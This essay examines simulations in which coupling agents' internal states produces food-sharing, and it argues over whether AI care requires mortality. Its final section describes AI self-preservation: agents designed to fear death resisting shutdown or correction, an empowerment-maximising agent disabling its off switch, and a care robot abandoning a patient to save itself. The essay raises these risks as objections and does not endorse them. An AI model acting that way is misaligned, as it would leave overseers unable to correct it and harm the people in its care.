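### Seeing a need and sharing it

Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, modelled their first simulation on brown capuchin monkeys, which share food through a mesh when only one of them can reach it. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a one in ten chance of becoming low at each step, and only food restores it. The possessor can eat or pass food to the partner. If either agent's energy stays low for ten steps, the run ends for both. Yoshida and Man trained possessors under four conditions:

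- None: the reward depended only on the possessor's own energy.
- Cognitive empathy: the possessor could also see the partner's energy, but this didn't affect its reward.
- Affective empathy: the possessor couldn't see the partner's energy, but the two were coupled.
- Full empathy: the possessor could see the partner's energy and the two were coupled.

They trained each kind 20 times. Possessors with no empathy or only cognitive empathy did not learn to keep their partners going, and their runs stayed short. Coupled possessors did, even when they couldn't see whether the partner was hungry. Those that couldn't see this kept the partner supplied by passing food very often, while possessors with full empathy passed food mainly when the partner needed it.

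The same division appeared when the possessor had to carry food along a corridor, and when two agents moved freely around a field. In the field, an agent whose energy dropped too far couldn't move, and only the other agent could save it. In one run with affective empathy, an agent collected food and brought it back to its stuck partner.

These agents had direct access to each other's energy, which real animals don't. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) gave each agent an outward expression of its internal state, a list of five numbers that served as something like a facial expression. The possessor could learn to decode expressions by comparing its own expression with its own energy, then apply what it had learned to its partner. The table shows the average number of steps for which both agents survived in the corridor. Where there are two figures, the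 possessor received the raw expression in one version and the decoded expression in the other.

| Possessor | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive empathy only | 356 and 342 | 368 and 295 |
| Affective empathy only | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Full empathy | 2,625 and 2,812 | 1,125 and 1,182 |

Coupling again made the main difference. Training the decoder clearly helped possessors with full empathy. It may also have helped those with affective empathy alone, but the margins are wide (±558 steps with training and ±795 without). Yoshida and Man did not expect an untrained decoder to help at all in the corridor, and they can't yet fully explain why it did.

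Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, reproduced the main result with a much smaller program that he could inspect step by step. In his one-step version, the possessor of the food starts with an energy of 0.55 and its partner with 0.20. Without coupling, the possessor eats the food, and they finish at 0.79 and 0.19. With a coupling weight of 0.95, it passes the food to its partner, and they finish at 0.54 and 0.44. The possessor switches from eating to passing at a weight of about 0.91. When Sanyal disabled the coupling, or gave the possessor false information about its partner's energy, the possessor stopped helping.

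In these simulations, perceiving another agent's need is not enough to make the possessor help. The need has to change the possessor's own state. This is not very surprising, since knowing that somebody is hungry gives an agent no reason to feed them unless it already gives their hunger some weight. A torturer, for example, may know exactly how his victim feels and carry on. Sanyal points out that without coupling, information about the partner has no route by which to affect his program's choices, though he doesn't rule out that observation could lead to helping in a richer system. Yoshida and Man likewise show that in their first simulation, a possessor concerned only with its own energy always does best to eat.

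### Paying an agent to be kind

One reply to the claim that care needs mortality is that designers could train concern for others directly. Yoshida and Man's coupled agents are very nearly an example. Their reward is the reduction in the combined drive, which equals the reduction in the possessor's own drive plus half the reduction in its partner's, so it in effect rewards the possessor for every improvement in its partner's condition.

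Sanyal says that in his program, the partner's distress changes the possessor's internal state, and the program then chooses whatever is best for that state, without a separate reward for the partner's welfare. This might matter in new situations, where a reward for one kind of help might not carry over to another. But he doesn't compare his program with one that directly rewards the partner's welfare, so his results can't show that his approach produces better care.

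The arithmetic also raises a problem for the claim that care depends on the carer's vulnerability. Suppose the possessor in the first table never got hungry. Eating would earn it nothing, and passing the meal would still earn it 0.075, so it would always feed its partner. Hunger gives it only a reason to keep the food. At a weight of 0.5, passing earns more than eating only if the partner is roughly twice as far from its set point as the possessor is. Once the possessor's energy falls below about −0.53, passing would earn more only if the partner were past −1, where the run ends, so the possessor always eats.

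Sanyal's agents also stopped helping when he made living and moving use more energy. Under these conditions, no coupling weight he tried led the possessor to help its partner within the time allowed, perhaps partly because the longer task took too much energy.

The decoder does give vulnerability a useful role, since Yoshida and Man's possessors learned to read hunger in others from having been hungry themselves. People who have been bereaved are often better at comforting the bereaved for a similar reason. This shows that vulnerability can help an agent understand what somebody needs, but not that it makes the agent want to help. An agent might also gain that understanding in other ways, as a good midwife can without having given birth.

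### What happened when the agents died

Yoshida and Man's agents were vulnerable in all four conditions, so their vulnerability can't explain why only some of them helped. The possessor's survival even depended on its partner's, because a run ended for both if either failed. With cognitive empathy, the possessor could see its partner failing but still didn't learn to help.

This is weaker evidence against Christov-Moore and colleagues' third and fourth steps than it looks, because these agents had little reason to prolong a run. They were rewarded only for changes in drive. Apart from discounting, those rewards add up to the difference between starting and final drive, so a long run earned hardly more than a short one that ended in the same condition. Sanyal removed the shared fate altogether, so the possessor continued even if its partner died, and coupled possessors still helped.

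Christov-Moore and colleagues also cite simulations in which agents try to maximise the variety of their future actions and states. Such agents avoid death without any special reward for surviving, because a dead agent has no variety at all. In one simulation, an agent gives up some of its own freedom of action so that a pet can move around more. This is their best evidence for a link between mortality and care, because death affects what the agent does. But the agent helps the pet when its designers include the pet's states among those whose variety it maximises, and an agent that couldn't die would have the same reason to help.

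Researchers could test whether mortality matters by comparing mortal agents with agents that can't die, with and without coupling in each case. If Christov-Moore and colleagues are right, mortal agents should begin to help even without coupling, provided that they live long enough and depend on one another. The experiments so far have compared only coupled with uncoupled agents. They support the claim that an agent will help another if its own state depends on how the other fares. This dependence is close to what Kolodny calls emotional vulnerability, except that it involves no emotion. The experiments don't show that the agent has to be open to any other kind of harm, and they don't test whether it has to be able to die.

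### Whether the stakes are real

Shakeri would say that none of these agents has anything at stake. An agent in a simulation has "infinite lives", because its death is only a number that ends one run before the next begins. The value it assigns to its situation is arbitrary, whereas people fear a cliff because they can die. He thinks such a machine copies what emotion does without having the emotion. Sanyal also says his results are not evidence of empathy, consciousness or moral status.

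Christov-Moore and colleagues agree that a run followed by a reset isn't a real death. They want terminal states from which nobody brings the agent back. An engineer could arrange this by building a robot that wears out for good and keeping no record of it. But permanent failure isn't enough to make survival matter to a machine, since a light bulb also burns out for good and nothing is at stake for it. It isn't enough even if the machine also tries to prevent its own failure, because a thermostat could switch itself off to avoid overheating without minding whether it overheats.

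A machine doesn't seem to need to face permanent loss to have something at stake. In Chiang's story, the hackers' copy of Nyyti suffers terribly, and its suffering matters even though the original is safe. If a machine can feel pain, it has something at stake even if its makers restore it every night. If it feels nothing, destroying its backups doesn't give it anything it could mind losing.

In *What AI needs to learn about dying*, the physicist Steane argues for mortality on different grounds. Steane says that we trust people who have something to lose if they're wrong, so an AI would have to be able to suffer "and, perhaps, to die" before it could earn our trust. It would have to foresee its death, which couldn't be too far off, and it couldn't be sure of a new life afterwards. A mind with reliable backups would fail this last condition. But people also stake their jobs, reputations and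 friendships, and a digital mind could lose a friend's good opinion despite its backups. As Steane acknowledges, making a sacrifice to deliver a message shows only that the messenger is committed, and we need other evidence to tell whether the commitment is to good or ill.

### A robot that doesn't want to be switched off

The most serious practical objection is that an agent designed to fear its end may harm people to protect itself. Christov-Moore and colleagues accept that such an agent might resist shutdown or correction. They reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one may accept correction because it shares our priorities. They also expect an agent that understands irreversible harm to be cautious about drastic actions.

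By their own measure, switching an agent off reduces its empowerment to zero. An agent that maximises empowerment therefore has a reason to disable its off switch, unless it gives enough weight to what people want. Its caution about irreversible harm might not prevent this, because disabling the switch keeps more of the agent's own options open.

A care robot might have enough charge to fetch a patient's medicine from the next building or to return to its charger, but not both. If running out of power would destroy it, a robot designed to preserve itself has a reason to leave the patient without her medicine. A robot that cared about the patient and was indifferent to its own survival would fetch the medicine. The frightened father in Epictetus also put himself first when he left his sick daughter, though he had only his own distress to escape.

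People admire nurses who stay with infectious patients partly because the nurses have something to lose. A robot that risked nothing would deserve less admiration for staying, but the patient would still get her medicine. If she also wanted the robot to love her, it would help her to know that it cared how she was, but not that it was afraid of dying.

Otto's designers could make him mortal by deleting his backups. If he was already fond of Clara, he might then value their time together more, as some people do after a frightening diagnosis, and she would have more reason to worry about him. If he had never cared how she was, he would be no fonder of her, and he would have another reason to put himself first, because he could now die.
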